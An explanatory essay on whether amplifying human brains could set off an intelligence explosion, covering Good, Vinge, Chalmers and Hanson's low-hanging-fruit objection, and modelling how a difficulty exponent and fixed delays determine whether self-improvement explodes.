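# Can Amplifying Human Brains Lead to an Intelligence Explosion? The Routes and Hanson's Low-Hanging-Fruit Objection

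## What would it mean for smarter people to set off an intelligence explosion?

Intelligence amplification means raising the problem-solving ability of human minds, as opposed to building artificial ones. Some writers hold that it could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop in which each gain in intelligence makes the next gain come sooner or larger, because smarter people would be better at making people smarter. If scientists found a way to improve the brain, some of the people who benefited would be scientists, who would then find a better way sooner. Their successors would do the same, until human minds were far beyond their present range. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on artificial intelligence, gave the example of brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it. People who thought better because of such devices would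 probably design the next generation of them.

The claim that such a loop exists is fairly modest. An explosion also requires the loop to sustain itself. Yudkowsky distinguishes the two claims and compares the stronger one to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is one half, a hundred improvements lead to fifty more, those lead to twenty-five, and the process dies out after about two hundred in all. With an average of 1.1, a hundred lead to 110, those lead to 121, and the numbers grow until some outside limit stops them. People still become smarter in the first case, perhaps much smarter, but there is no explosion.

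### From Good's machines to improved people

The argument for an intelligence explosion began with machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to work on its own successor. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

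In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructed this reasoning step by step and found that it depends mostly on one assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, a mind that is 10 percent better than its maker must be able to produce a successor that is better by a similar margin. If the margin shrinks at every step, intelligence may level off no matter how many successors are built.

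The assumption is harder to defend for people than for machines. A machine's builders know how they built it, but a neuroscientist with an improved brain would still have to find out how brains work, largely through slow experiments on living tissue. A machine that designs machines uses the same ability that produced it, but a person who gains thirty IQ points from a drug does not thereby learn pharmacology. The gain leads to further gains only if some of the improved people go into the relevant research, and only if that research was short of brainpower rather than money, volunteers or time. People also take about two decades to grow up, whereas a finished machine can be copied within a day.

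Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. He says ordinary reproduction, the only method that currently produces human-level minds, is not obviously extendible, because better sex does not produce smarter babies. He allows that genetic engineering might change that, but he expects the speed of biological tissue and the architecture of the brain to impose limits. He therefore regards enhancement that keeps a biological core as "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion.

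Good had considered the human version himself. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he asked what would follow if machines could never rise above uninspired work. He thought the main hope of "explosive" progress in the sciences and arts would then lie with "specially bred men and women". By "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had yet known, and he did not describe bred geniuses breeding greater geniuses in turn. The only further step he suggested was that the bred geniuses might get machines past that limit, though he thought there was probably no such limit. In a note to the same essay, he suggested two physical constraints on human intelligence that would not apply to a machine the size of a building: neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and heads about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy.

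### Vinge's case for starting with the brain

Three decades later, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways technology might produce minds more intelligent than humans. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks and their users might do so as a whole; interfaces might join people and computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the natural human intellect. Once such minds were driving progress, he saw no reason why they should not create still more intelligent ones, even faster. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

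Vinge used the phrase "intelligence amplification" only for computer networks and human-computer interfaces. He thought this approach was very likely much easier than pure artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Extending a person's mind requires much less understanding of what a mind is than building a complete one from nothing. He cited conjectural precedent in biology, including a speculation that life itself began as an adjunct to more primitive, crystalline forms. He also observed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

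The remark about tests is easy to accept, but it describes a person working with a computer, and the person alone is no smarter afterward. The argument from a head start is better. Evolution has already produced a working general intelligence, so any improvement to it starts from a high level. But a head start helps with the first improvement and doesn't guarantee a second, because a working system that nobody understands may be harder to improve than a cruder one whose design is known. Vinge acknowledged the engineering difficulties. He wrote that tapping the optic nerve might give a link of about a million bits per second, but only with detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be "vastly more intractable".

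The economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's paper from thirteen people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Hanson's own objection was that the easiest improvements come first, so the ones that remain are harder.

The term is older than Vinge's paper, and at first had little to do with changing brains. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed a machine that would multiply a person's power to select good answers, much as a steam engine multiplies muscle power. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the interactive computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart applied the idea to a trained person together with tools, language and methods, and said explicitly that this implied no attempt to raise native intelligence.

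People have proposed several ways to raise human intelligence. People might take drugs, train their minds, or grow up in better conditions. Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) might choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence (embryo selection). Geneticists might edit genes, or run several generations of selection in the laboratory before any child is born (iterated embryo selection). Surgeons might connect brains to computers. In the most radical proposal, engineers might make an upload, a working computer emulation of a particular person's brain, which Hanson calls an "em".

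### What an IQ point measures

Estimates of how much these methods could achieve are usually given in IQ points. To make the scale, psychologists test a large sample of people, rank the results, and assign scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. On the resulting bell curve, about 68 percent of people score between 85 and 115, about 2.3 percent above 130, roughly one in 740 above 145, and roughly one in 30,000 above 160. An IQ score is therefore a person's rank among people of the same age, and IQ points are not units of thinking in the way that kilograms are units of mass.

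The rank is interesting because people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as number series or mentally rotating shapes. General cognitive ability, or *g*, is the name for what the tests have in common, and IQ is an estimate of it. Some deny that *g* corresponds to anything real; Chalmers notes one argument that it is a statistical artefact. Whoever is right, the concept is a useful reminder that a higher score doesn't always mean greater general ability. Someone who practises number series will raise their score without improving the broad ability that would help with a problem in genetics.

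Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences among its members. Twin studies commonly estimate it at between 0.5 and 0.8 for adult IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. If heritability is 0.6, the genetic part of the variance is 135, and its square root gives a genetic standard deviation of about 11.6 points. Embryo selection relies on this genetic variation. Heritability does not measure how much of one person's intelligence comes from genes, and a high figure does not rule out improvement by other means. Height is highly heritable, for example, yet better food has made whole nations taller.

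IQ is a poor guide beyond the human range. Ashby remarked that few people score above 150 and no one scores above 200. With a standard deviation of 15, a score of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in 76 billion would reach. Only about eight billion people are alive, so psychologists could not assemble a sample to calibrate such a score. Ashby nonetheless wrote of giving a brain-worker "an I.Q. of a million", by analogy with a workman who commands ten thousand times the power of his own muscles. The analogy treats IQ like horsepower, but IQ has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% smarter than a person with an IQ of 100. A projected gain of several hundred points is a count of the standard deviations a method might add, not a measure of how well the resulting person would think.

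Even within the human range, IQ is a proxy for the ability that drives the self-improvement loop. Chalmers shows that the argument for an explosion works without a general notion of intelligence, as long as some capacity grows along with the ability to create systems that have it and is linked to whatever else people care about. For human amplification, that capacity is skill at improving human minds. Among living people, this skill presumably correlates with IQ to some degree, but we can't assume that the correlation holds for minds unlike any that have existed.

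### Three tests for any route

Any proposed route to an explosion faces three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

1. Does it raise ability at all?
2. How large can the gain become?
3. Does each gain shorten or enlarge the next round?

Experiments can test whether a method raises ability, provided that the comparison is fair and the gain lasts and extends beyond the tasks people trained on. The size of the gain is more complicated, because a method may work only once or may be repeatable, and because thinking faster is different from thinking better. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight. Chalmers also does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. Speed still matters to the improvement loop, since faster researchers would finish the next improvement sooner.

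Whether amplification leads to an explosion depends on the cycle time and on how much each round of improvement adds. The cycle time is the time from starting work on one improvement to having improved minds at work on the next. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every generation is more intelligent than the last, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

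A route can also fail simply because each round of improvement takes longer than the last. Suppose that scientists spend twenty years developing a course of injections that permanently adds 30 IQ points to any adult, enough to lift an average person into what is now the top 2.3 percent. Researchers who take the injections work three times as fast, but a second treatment, which adds another 30 points, needs ten times as much research as the first. It takes 67 more years (twenty times ten, divided by three). If the same ratios hold again, a third takes 222 years, so people gain 90 points in about three centuries. If researchers instead worked ten times as fast and each treatment needed only three times as much research as the last, the second would take six years and the third less than two, which would be the start of an intelligence explosion. A clinical trial measuring the first treatment's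 effect on IQ would give the same result in both cases.

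## What did Robin Hanson argue about low-hanging fruit?

In *Some Skepticism*, his short contribution to the 1998 collection, Hanson objected that the easiest improvements come first. People often cite the text for a claim about human enhancement that he did not make there.

### The engineer who gets 1 percent smarter

Hanson picked out two claims in Vinge's paper. The first was that smarter entities would produce still smarter ones faster, and the second was that people could no more understand those entities than goldfish can understand people. The low-hanging-fruit objection concerns only the first claim.

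Hanson wrote that some people picture a single engineer working to make itself 1 percent smarter. They treat intelligence as a multiplier on productivity, so that a smarter engineer finishes the same mental task sooner with the same resources. They also assume that the task stays equally hard however smart the engineer becomes. Suppose the first improvement takes 100 days. The engineer then works 1 percent faster, so the next improvement takes about 99 days and the one after that about 98. Each improvement takes about 1 percent less time than the last, so even an endless series of them would take only 10,100 days, or just under 28 years. The engineer would double its intelligence in about 14 years, double it again in the next seven, and pass every finite level before the 28 years are over.

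Hanson answered that the task need not stay equally hard. An engineer who wants to become more productive will probably make the easiest improvements first, leaving the harder ones for later. If each improvement takes 2 percent more work than the last but makes the engineer only 1 percent faster, the wait between improvements grows from 100 days to 101 and then 102, so the engineer keeps getting smarter but more and more slowly.

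The outcome therefore depends on whether difficulty rises faster than ability. Hanson said only that the task "can" get harder. He gave no rate and relied on examples rather than a model. Mitchell Porter, another contributor to the collection, suggested modelling the process by assuming a relationship between the difficulty of raising intelligence and the resources of whoever is trying to raise it, but warned "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

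### Four kinds of progress that did not speed up

Schooling has the kind of feedback loop an intelligence explosion requires, because students who learn more also get better at learning. But teachers cover the most valuable concepts first, so eventually another year of school adds little to a student's productivity.

Factory workers also improve with practice, but their progress typically slows according to a power law. Suppose that each doubling of the number of units a team has built cuts the time per unit by 20 percent. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The team needs to build only one more unit to get the first 20 percent cut, but after a thousand units it has to build another thousand to cut the time by 20 percent again.

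Hanson's other two examples were larger. Average IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, but at a steady rate rather than an accelerating one. He attributed this trend, known as the Flynn effect, to better ways of thinking and teaching. Computers had also made engineers much "smarter" in practice for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Hanson argued that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

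None of these processes ran away, but they followed very different curves. The benefits of schooling level off, and factory workers keep improving, but more and more slowly. IQ scores rose by roughly similar amounts each decade. Chips improved by a roughly constant percentage each year, and doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies the starting figure by more than 30 million. If human intelligence could grow like that, most people would be worried even if the doubling time stayed constant. The examples are good evidence against assuming that a feedback loop must accelerate, but much weaker evidence that the total gain will be small.

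These examples are also hard to apply to enhanced brains, because the brain itself stayed the same in all of them. Schooling may level off because an ordinary brain can absorb only so much, and a treatment that changed the brain might raise that limit. In most of the examples, the people who improved were also not the ones producing the improvement. Children who outscored their parents on IQ tests mostly did not grow up to work on raising IQ. Chip design is the best of the four examples, because engineers use current computers to design the next generation of chips, although Yudkowsky has objected that the engineers' own brains never changed.

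### Why higher output need not mean faster growth

Hanson then considered whether Vinge might have meant that economic growth would accelerate. If people become smarter or think faster, some kinds of production become cheaper, and world output makes a one-time jump. Suppose the economy grows by 3 percent a year, and a new drug makes everyone more productive, raising output by an extra 10 percent. The world gets about three years' worth of growth at once, then returns to 3 percent a year. According to Hanson, the large economic literature on growth offered little support for any simple, direct relation between growth rates and intelligence.

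One objection to Hanson's argument is that smarter people have more ideas, and new ideas make economies grow. Hanson partly agreed. He accepted that there was some reason to suspect that growth rates rise with the size of the world economy, and said that a gain in intelligence could count as an increase in that size. But in that case the same process had been at work for millennia, so it gave no reason to expect growth faster than the historical trend, which already includes some acceleration.

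This is a smaller obstacle to an explosion than it appears, since an accelerating trend can lead to extraordinary growth if it continues. The argument also treats extra intelligence as equivalent to any other way of enlarging the economy. A world with twice as many factories might not make discoveries as quickly as a world whose best researchers could solve problems that no one can solve now. We can't learn much about the difference from economic history, because it contains no sudden, large increase in people's inborn ability.

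### What Hanson meant by the phrase

Hanson used the phrase "low-hanging fruit" only once in his comment, in a paragraph about what he accepted in Vinge's picture. He thought that uploads would probably begin to appear within the next century, and he could see "spurts of economic growth" as people made the easy modifications to them, which were the low-hanging fruit. He expected a further boost because uploads would escape the biological limits on how fast humans can reproduce. The low-hanging fruit was therefore a reason to expect faster growth for a time. Encyclopedia entries tend to present the comment instead as scepticism about amplifying human intelligence, on the grounds that further gains become harder once people have used up the low-hanging fruit. Hanson did not discuss drugs, genes or brain implants.

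Summaries usually attach the phrase "low-hanging fruit" to the argument about the engineer, which comes immediately after it. This is a reasonable inference, because the argument applies to any mind that works on improving itself, whether it consists of neurons or software, and people who want to improve brains will presumably also start with the cheapest and most obvious methods.

Hanson's claims about uploads are harder to apply to living brains. Engineers could run an upload on a faster computer, copy it before trying a modification, and go back to the copy if the modification failed. Nobody can do this with a living brain, so there may be far fewer easy improvements to begin with, and each attempt will take longer.

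Biology may be the more favourable case in one respect, though. Many genetic variants each have a small effect on intelligence, and these effects largely add up. Once geneticists know which variants matter, using the five-hundredth may be little harder than using the first. Difficulty may therefore rise slowly for some methods and steeply for others, and we can't tell which from Hanson's general argument.

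### The exchange with Vinge and More

Vinge replied to each commentator, but his reply to Hanson was almost entirely about whether superhumans would be knowable. He admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that human-level minds could understand higher ones in a general way. He had also come to find it more plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath.

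Vinge based his argument about speed on an analogy with the past. People adapt far faster than natural selection does because they can run through possibilities in their heads instead of trying each one out in the world. Computers that run simulations faster than brains might bring a similar speedup. But testing ideas faster does not stop good ones from becoming harder to find, and Vinge did not discuss that point with Hanson.

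Vinge came closest to it in his reply to the philosopher Max More. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why superhuman minds had never arrived, and proposed a rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to that maximum, so a millionfold improvement would add only six times that amount. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but he took this severe form of diminishing returns seriously as a way for progress to fail.

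More was certain that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not yet used it to make anyone smarter. Very fast minds would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people to cooperate. More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

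This sounds much like Hanson's argument, but More thought that once superintelligence existed, the next level should be easier to develop. He based his case on the difficulty of the first step and the slowness of the outside world, so it does not support the idea that improvements run out. For biological enhancement, More's point about waiting for experiments may be a more serious objection than Hanson's, since clinical trials would take years even if good ideas were plentiful.

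The debate continued in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Hanson now regarded timing as the central issue. He said most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might create superhuman minds over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that comparable changes could come within a few years. In a message on *Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson took Vinge to be saying that progress speeds up when the processors behind it speed up. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

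Hal Finney, another member of the list, answered that computers might have been too small a share of the world's thinking power to make a difference, but that their share would grow. Hanson replied that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their current rate, the economy might double every two years, but he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Yudkowsky had a more explicit argument. If computers as capable as human researchers took two years to double computer speed, the faster machines would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and the total would never exceed four years. This argument has the same form as the self-improving engineer example, with doublings instead of 1 percent steps. Hanson countered that the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working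 on it, though he asked whether anyone on the list had figures. Yudkowsky said he had meant the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback.

Hanson also asked Yudkowsky which other kinds of growth he would accept as relevant comparisons, and listed candidates including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and scientific progress. If so many different processes failed to explode, an exception would be surprising. But few of them resemble a mind redesigning itself, which weakens the comparison.

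On the list, Vinge agreed that intelligence amplification, by which he meant linking people closely with computers, might be slow to develop, but he thought it might be explosive once it happened. He ranked a sudden takeoff from distributed computer systems first among his scenarios, no singularity second, and amplification third, tied with a gradual merging of people and technology. He did not explain why amplification would become explosive after a slow start, which was the step Hanson questioned. Hanson eventually gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed and would not defend them.

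By the end of September, Hanson was stressing that he had not ruled out a singularity. In a message of 27 September, he complained that its supporters had not made clear what it was or offered a coherent argument for it.

### Hanson's later versions

By then he had worked out what such an argument would have to show. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a simple model of the world economy to ask what very fast growth requires. In the model, the world devotes a fraction *s* of its capital to making more capital, and *A* is the annual return on the worst project that still attracts investment. With a standard assumption about people's attitude to risk, supply and demand balance when

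*A* = (*p* − *n*) / (*i* − *s*)

Here *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3 percent a year, *n* is population growth, then 1.4 percent, and *i* is the share of a project's total return that goes to the investor. Hanson set *i*, somewhat arbitrarily, at one half. For 1995 he estimated *s* at 0.34, which makes *A* 10 percent. Growth per person is *sA* − *n*, or 2 percent. If *s* rose to 0.45, *A* would have to be 32 percent and growth per person would be 13 percent a year. At 0.49, *A* would have to be 160 percent and growth per person would be about 77 percent. Both grow without limit as *s* approaches one half.

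Explosive growth is possible only if the world has so many good projects that even the worst one anybody funds earns a huge return. Hanson noted that investors do the best projects first, so returns may fall as well as rise. A technology that improves just one input soon runs into bottlenecks elsewhere. For example, free electricity generation would have only a minor effect in the short term, because most of the price of electricity covers transporting it. He concluded that no single technology was likely to produce explosive growth quickly, though all new technologies combined might do so in about 2150.

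Smarter people would come closer to meeting Hanson's condition than cheap electricity would, because almost every project needs human thought. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson later called human time and attention the one permanent shortage in the economy. He also restated his objection in a more balanced form. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, which he now called "the low-hanging fruit", and it speeds up as a larger economy lets people explore more innovations. Which effect is larger is then an empirical question.

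The evidence had made Hanson less sceptical about growth. In a March 2000 email, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he announced a revised paper in which he "basically" predicted a singularity within the next century. He based this on the history of growth, whose pattern he set out in 2008. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. In the industrial era, the world economy came to double about every 15 years. Another speedup of 60 to 250 times would cut that to between three weeks and three months, though Hanson's article gives a week to a month. Hanson later explained on his blog that his last draft was more cautious than the printed opening and said such a change "may" come.

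Hanson's favoured cause of an explosion in economic growth was the arrival of uploads. Cheap copies of ordinary workers would be enough to produce it, even if the uploads became no more intelligent. He could therefore predict a growth explosion while doubting that there would be an intelligence explosion.

In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he gave a different reason for those doubts. He compared searching for a theory of intelligence to searching for a theory of "betterness" that would improve someone's health, wealth, jokes and investments all at once. He argued that calling something intelligent mostly means that it has many useful capacities, and that there is generally no quick way to improve them all. He made an exception for removing a handicap. If a drug has left someone hardly able to think, stopping it improves many abilities together.

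The exception could matter a lot for human enhancement. If many small defects hold ordinary brains back, correcting them might raise a wide range of abilities without a grand theory of intelligence. The correlations behind *g* also suggest that human abilities are less separate than Hanson's comparison implies. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson answers that these correlations could arise because many parts of the brain contribute to each task.

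That answer was one of fifteen reasons he gave in the book for doubting a "local" explosion, in which one small team and its AI overtake the rest of the world within days to months. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the list in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Most of the reasons concern machines or a single winner, and have little bearing on a world where millions of people gradually become smarter. But Hanson also held that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. If he is right, a few thousand brilliant neuroscientists would speed up the next round of enhancement less than one might hope. Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the local explosion, but agreed with a reader that the studies Hanson cites are much less conclusive than his wording suggests.

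Hanson's view that innovation consists mostly of small steps also shaped his forecasts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. AI has since progressed much faster than that forecast implied, which is a reason to be cautious about the method behind it. Hanson said he might change his mind about intelligence if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and in particular evidence that the architecture of human brains differs in important ways from that of other prim
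ates' brains.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. Hanson has kept to his middle position. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discussed his argument that business firms are already superintelligences of a kind, and that they improve only slowly. The comparison has some force because firms do use their abilities to improve themselves. But they all recruit from the same human population, so we can't tell from their record how quickly they would improve if their recruits kept getting smarter.

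## When does growing difficulty stop an explosion, and when does it only delay one?

Hanson's self-improving engineer gets 1 percent faster with each improvement, but each improvement may take more work than the last. Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the required work grows.

### The 1 percent engineer, with numbers

Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each improvement makes later work 1% faster. If every improvement takes the same amount of work, an endless series of them takes 1 / (1 − 1/1.01) = 101 years.

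Now suppose each improvement needs 0.5 percent more work than the last. The task keeps getting harder, as Hanson said it might, but the engineer's speed grows twice as fast as the work. Each improvement therefore takes slightly less time than the one before, and the endless series takes 202 years, so the growing difficulty doubles the wait for the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

If each improvement takes 1 percent more work than the last, the two effects cancel. Every improvement then takes exactly a year, and the engineer's ability grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years. If the work grows by 2 percent each time, each improvement takes longer than the last, and ability rises in roughly a straight line. The table shows ability as a multiple of its starting level.

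| Extra work per improvement | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 101 | – | infinite at 101 years |
| 0.5% | 1.8 | 3.9 | about 10,000 | infinite at 202 years |
| 1% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.3 | exponential |
| 2% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | roughly linear |

After 50 years the four engineers are still fairly close together, although two of them are heading for infinity and two are not.

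### The difficulty exponent

The same reasoning works for any rate of growing difficulty. Let *I* be the speed at which a group of minds does the research that improves minds, with its starting level set at 1. (*I* is not an IQ score. A group with *I* = 2 finishes the same research in half the time.) Suppose that the work needed for the next 1 percent gain is proportional to *I* raised to the power *b*, the difficulty exponent. Because the group works at speed *I*, the time it needs is proportional to *I*^*b* divided by *I*. The proportional growth rate is therefore

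(1/*I*) × d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^(1 − *b*)

where *k* is the growth rate at the start, 1 percent a year for the engineer. The four rows of the table correspond to *b* of about 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.

If *b* is below 1, ability grows faster than difficulty, so the growth rate keeps rising and *I* becomes infinite after 1 / ((1 − *b*) × *k*) years. This gives 100 years for *b* = 0 and 200 for *b* = 0.5, almost the same as the step-by-step sums. If *b* equals 1, the growth rate stays at *k*. If *b* is above 1, the growth rate falls, and *I* eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/(*b* − 1), which means linearly for *b* = 2 and as the square root of time for *b* = 3.

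Growth never stops in any of these cases, even when *b* is large. Running out of easy improvements slows progress, but a ceiling requires something more, such as a level beyond which no amount of research helps. Good's worry about the size of human heads was about this kind of ceiling.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A model that produces one may still fit well over a large range of ability, then break down when some limit takes effect. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

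### Adding a delay that never shrinks

In the model so far, a fast enough mind can finish an improvement in a second. Real improvements also involve waiting, for example for the results of a trial or for a child to grow up. Suppose each improvement includes a fixed delay of *d* years on top of the work. Then at most *T*/*d* improvements fit into *T* years. If each one multiplies ability by 1.01, ability after *T* years cannot exceed 1.01^(*T*/*d*), which is finite for every *T*. This is true for any value of *b*, even if the work itself takes no time.

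A delay of one month would limit the engineer to twelve improvements a year. If difficulty never grows, the engineer would speed up for a long time, but instead of exploding, its ability would settle into exponential growth of just under 13 percent a year, doubling about every six years.

When each round takes a fixed time, ability stays finite at every date, even if the gains per round keep growing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes a case in which each round adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each round takes twenty years, this takes a century. It still counts as an intelligence explosion because each gain makes the next one larger.

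To reach infinity in a finite time, the cycle time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the tenth round takes a tenth of a year and the hundredth takes a hundredth, the total time still grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. If each round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into twice the length of the first, and even a small constant gain per round is enough. Cycle times close to zero are impossible for any method that involves growing tissue, and the paper describes them as highly unlikely even for AI.

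Delay also affects the speed of growth that is still far from infinite. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If the reactor had reached 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

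Thorstad makes a related point about bottlenecks. If researchers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. For human enhancement, the part they cannot speed up is probably the experiments. Even so, a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year.

### How fast does research get harder?

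The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied research productivity, the amount of progress that a given amount of research produces. They estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, a finding Thorstad cites against the idea of an explosion. Moore's law continued only because the industry put far more labour and money into research.

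An eighteen-fold fall is weaker support for Hanson than it seems, because chips improved so much over the same period. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million, while the work needed for each proportional gain rose by a factor of 18. Since 3 million to the power 0.19 is about 18, the difficulty exponent for transistors was only about 0.2.

Growing difficulty has a surprisingly small effect on Yudkowsky's old example of computers that do their own chip research, in which the whole series of doublings took four years. At an exponent of 0.2, which matches the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, each doubling needs about 14 percent more work than the last. The series then takes about 4.7 years, so the explosion is delayed by about eight months.

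That calculation very generously assumes that doubling the number of transistors doubles the speed of research. Suppose instead that chips with ten times as many transistors make chip researchers only 26 percent faster. Then *b*, measured against the researchers' own ability, is about 2, and there is no explosion. The same eighteen-fold fall is therefore compatible with an explosion or with none. Hanson observed that computers became vastly faster without speeding up progress very much, which suggests that the second assumption was closer to the truth while humans did the research.

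Other fields look worse than semiconductors. Thorstad cites figures for agriculture in rich countries, where research spending rose by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991 while the growth of crop yields slowed by 15 percent. Each unit of growth therefore cost nearly twice as much in 1991 as in 1971. If yields were growing by about 2 percent a year, the exponent was around 1.6. In medicine, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Medicine is the closest of the three fields to brain enhancement, but its exponent is hard to estimate because a count of approvals does not measure how much better the drugs became, and stricter approval rules probably explain part of the fall.

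### Why more researchers make the evidence hard to read

In all these fields, the amount of research grew while economists were trying to measure how hard it was. This growth can hide a large exponent. If *b* is 2 and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, ability settles into steady growth of 4 percent a year, because the extra researchers make up for the extra difficulty. An observer who saw only the steady growth might conclude that *b* was 1, but progress would slow once the number of researchers stopped growing. For chips, a doubling that took two years in 1971 would have taken about 36 years at the difficulty of 2014 if the workforce had stayed the same size.

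The raw figures can also overstate how fast problems get harder. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. If much of the extra research was wasted this way, productivity fell partly because of crowding and not only because the problems got harder. Yudkowsky suspects that something like this explains why science as a whole does not seem to advance much faster than it did when there were far fewer scientists.

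Human enhancement would make researchers better rather than more numerous. Yudkowsky argues that better minds are worth much more than additional ones, since no number of chimpanzees can do the work of one human. The gap between those two species is far larger than a gap of 15 IQ points between two people. Still, his argument is a fair reason not to use the returns from hiring more scientists to predict the returns from having smarter ones.

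Economic models of AI combine both effects. In the standard version, progress depends on research labour raised to a power *λ* (lambda), which is at most 1 because of stepping on toes, and difficulty rises with an exponent *β* (beta). If each improvement in AI software also lets the same computers do proportionately more research, growth becomes explosive when *λ* is greater than *β*, so diminishing returns alone do not prevent an explosion. Commenters on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper raised this objection. One cited Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who found that an economy able to turn its output into more AI workers can grow explosively even if ideas become much harder to find. In another reply, a reader pointed out that Thorstad had offered diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt and had not called them decisive.

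However, the models support an intelligence explosion in machines more strongly than one in people. An AI company that earns more money can buy more computers and run more AI workers on them within months. A society does not automatically have more children when it becomes smarter and richer, and any extra children would take far longer than months to become researchers. Without uploading, almost all of the feedback from human enhancement has to come from making each mind better rather than adding more minds.

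### Chalmers's assumption and Thorstad's criticism

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that design ability rises in step with intelligence. In the model, this means that the gains per round do not shrink, but it does not limit how long a round takes. If each generation of minds is 10 percent better than the last and takes twenty years to produce, intelligence grows by about half a percent a year. An explosion in finite time also requires the rounds to get shorter.

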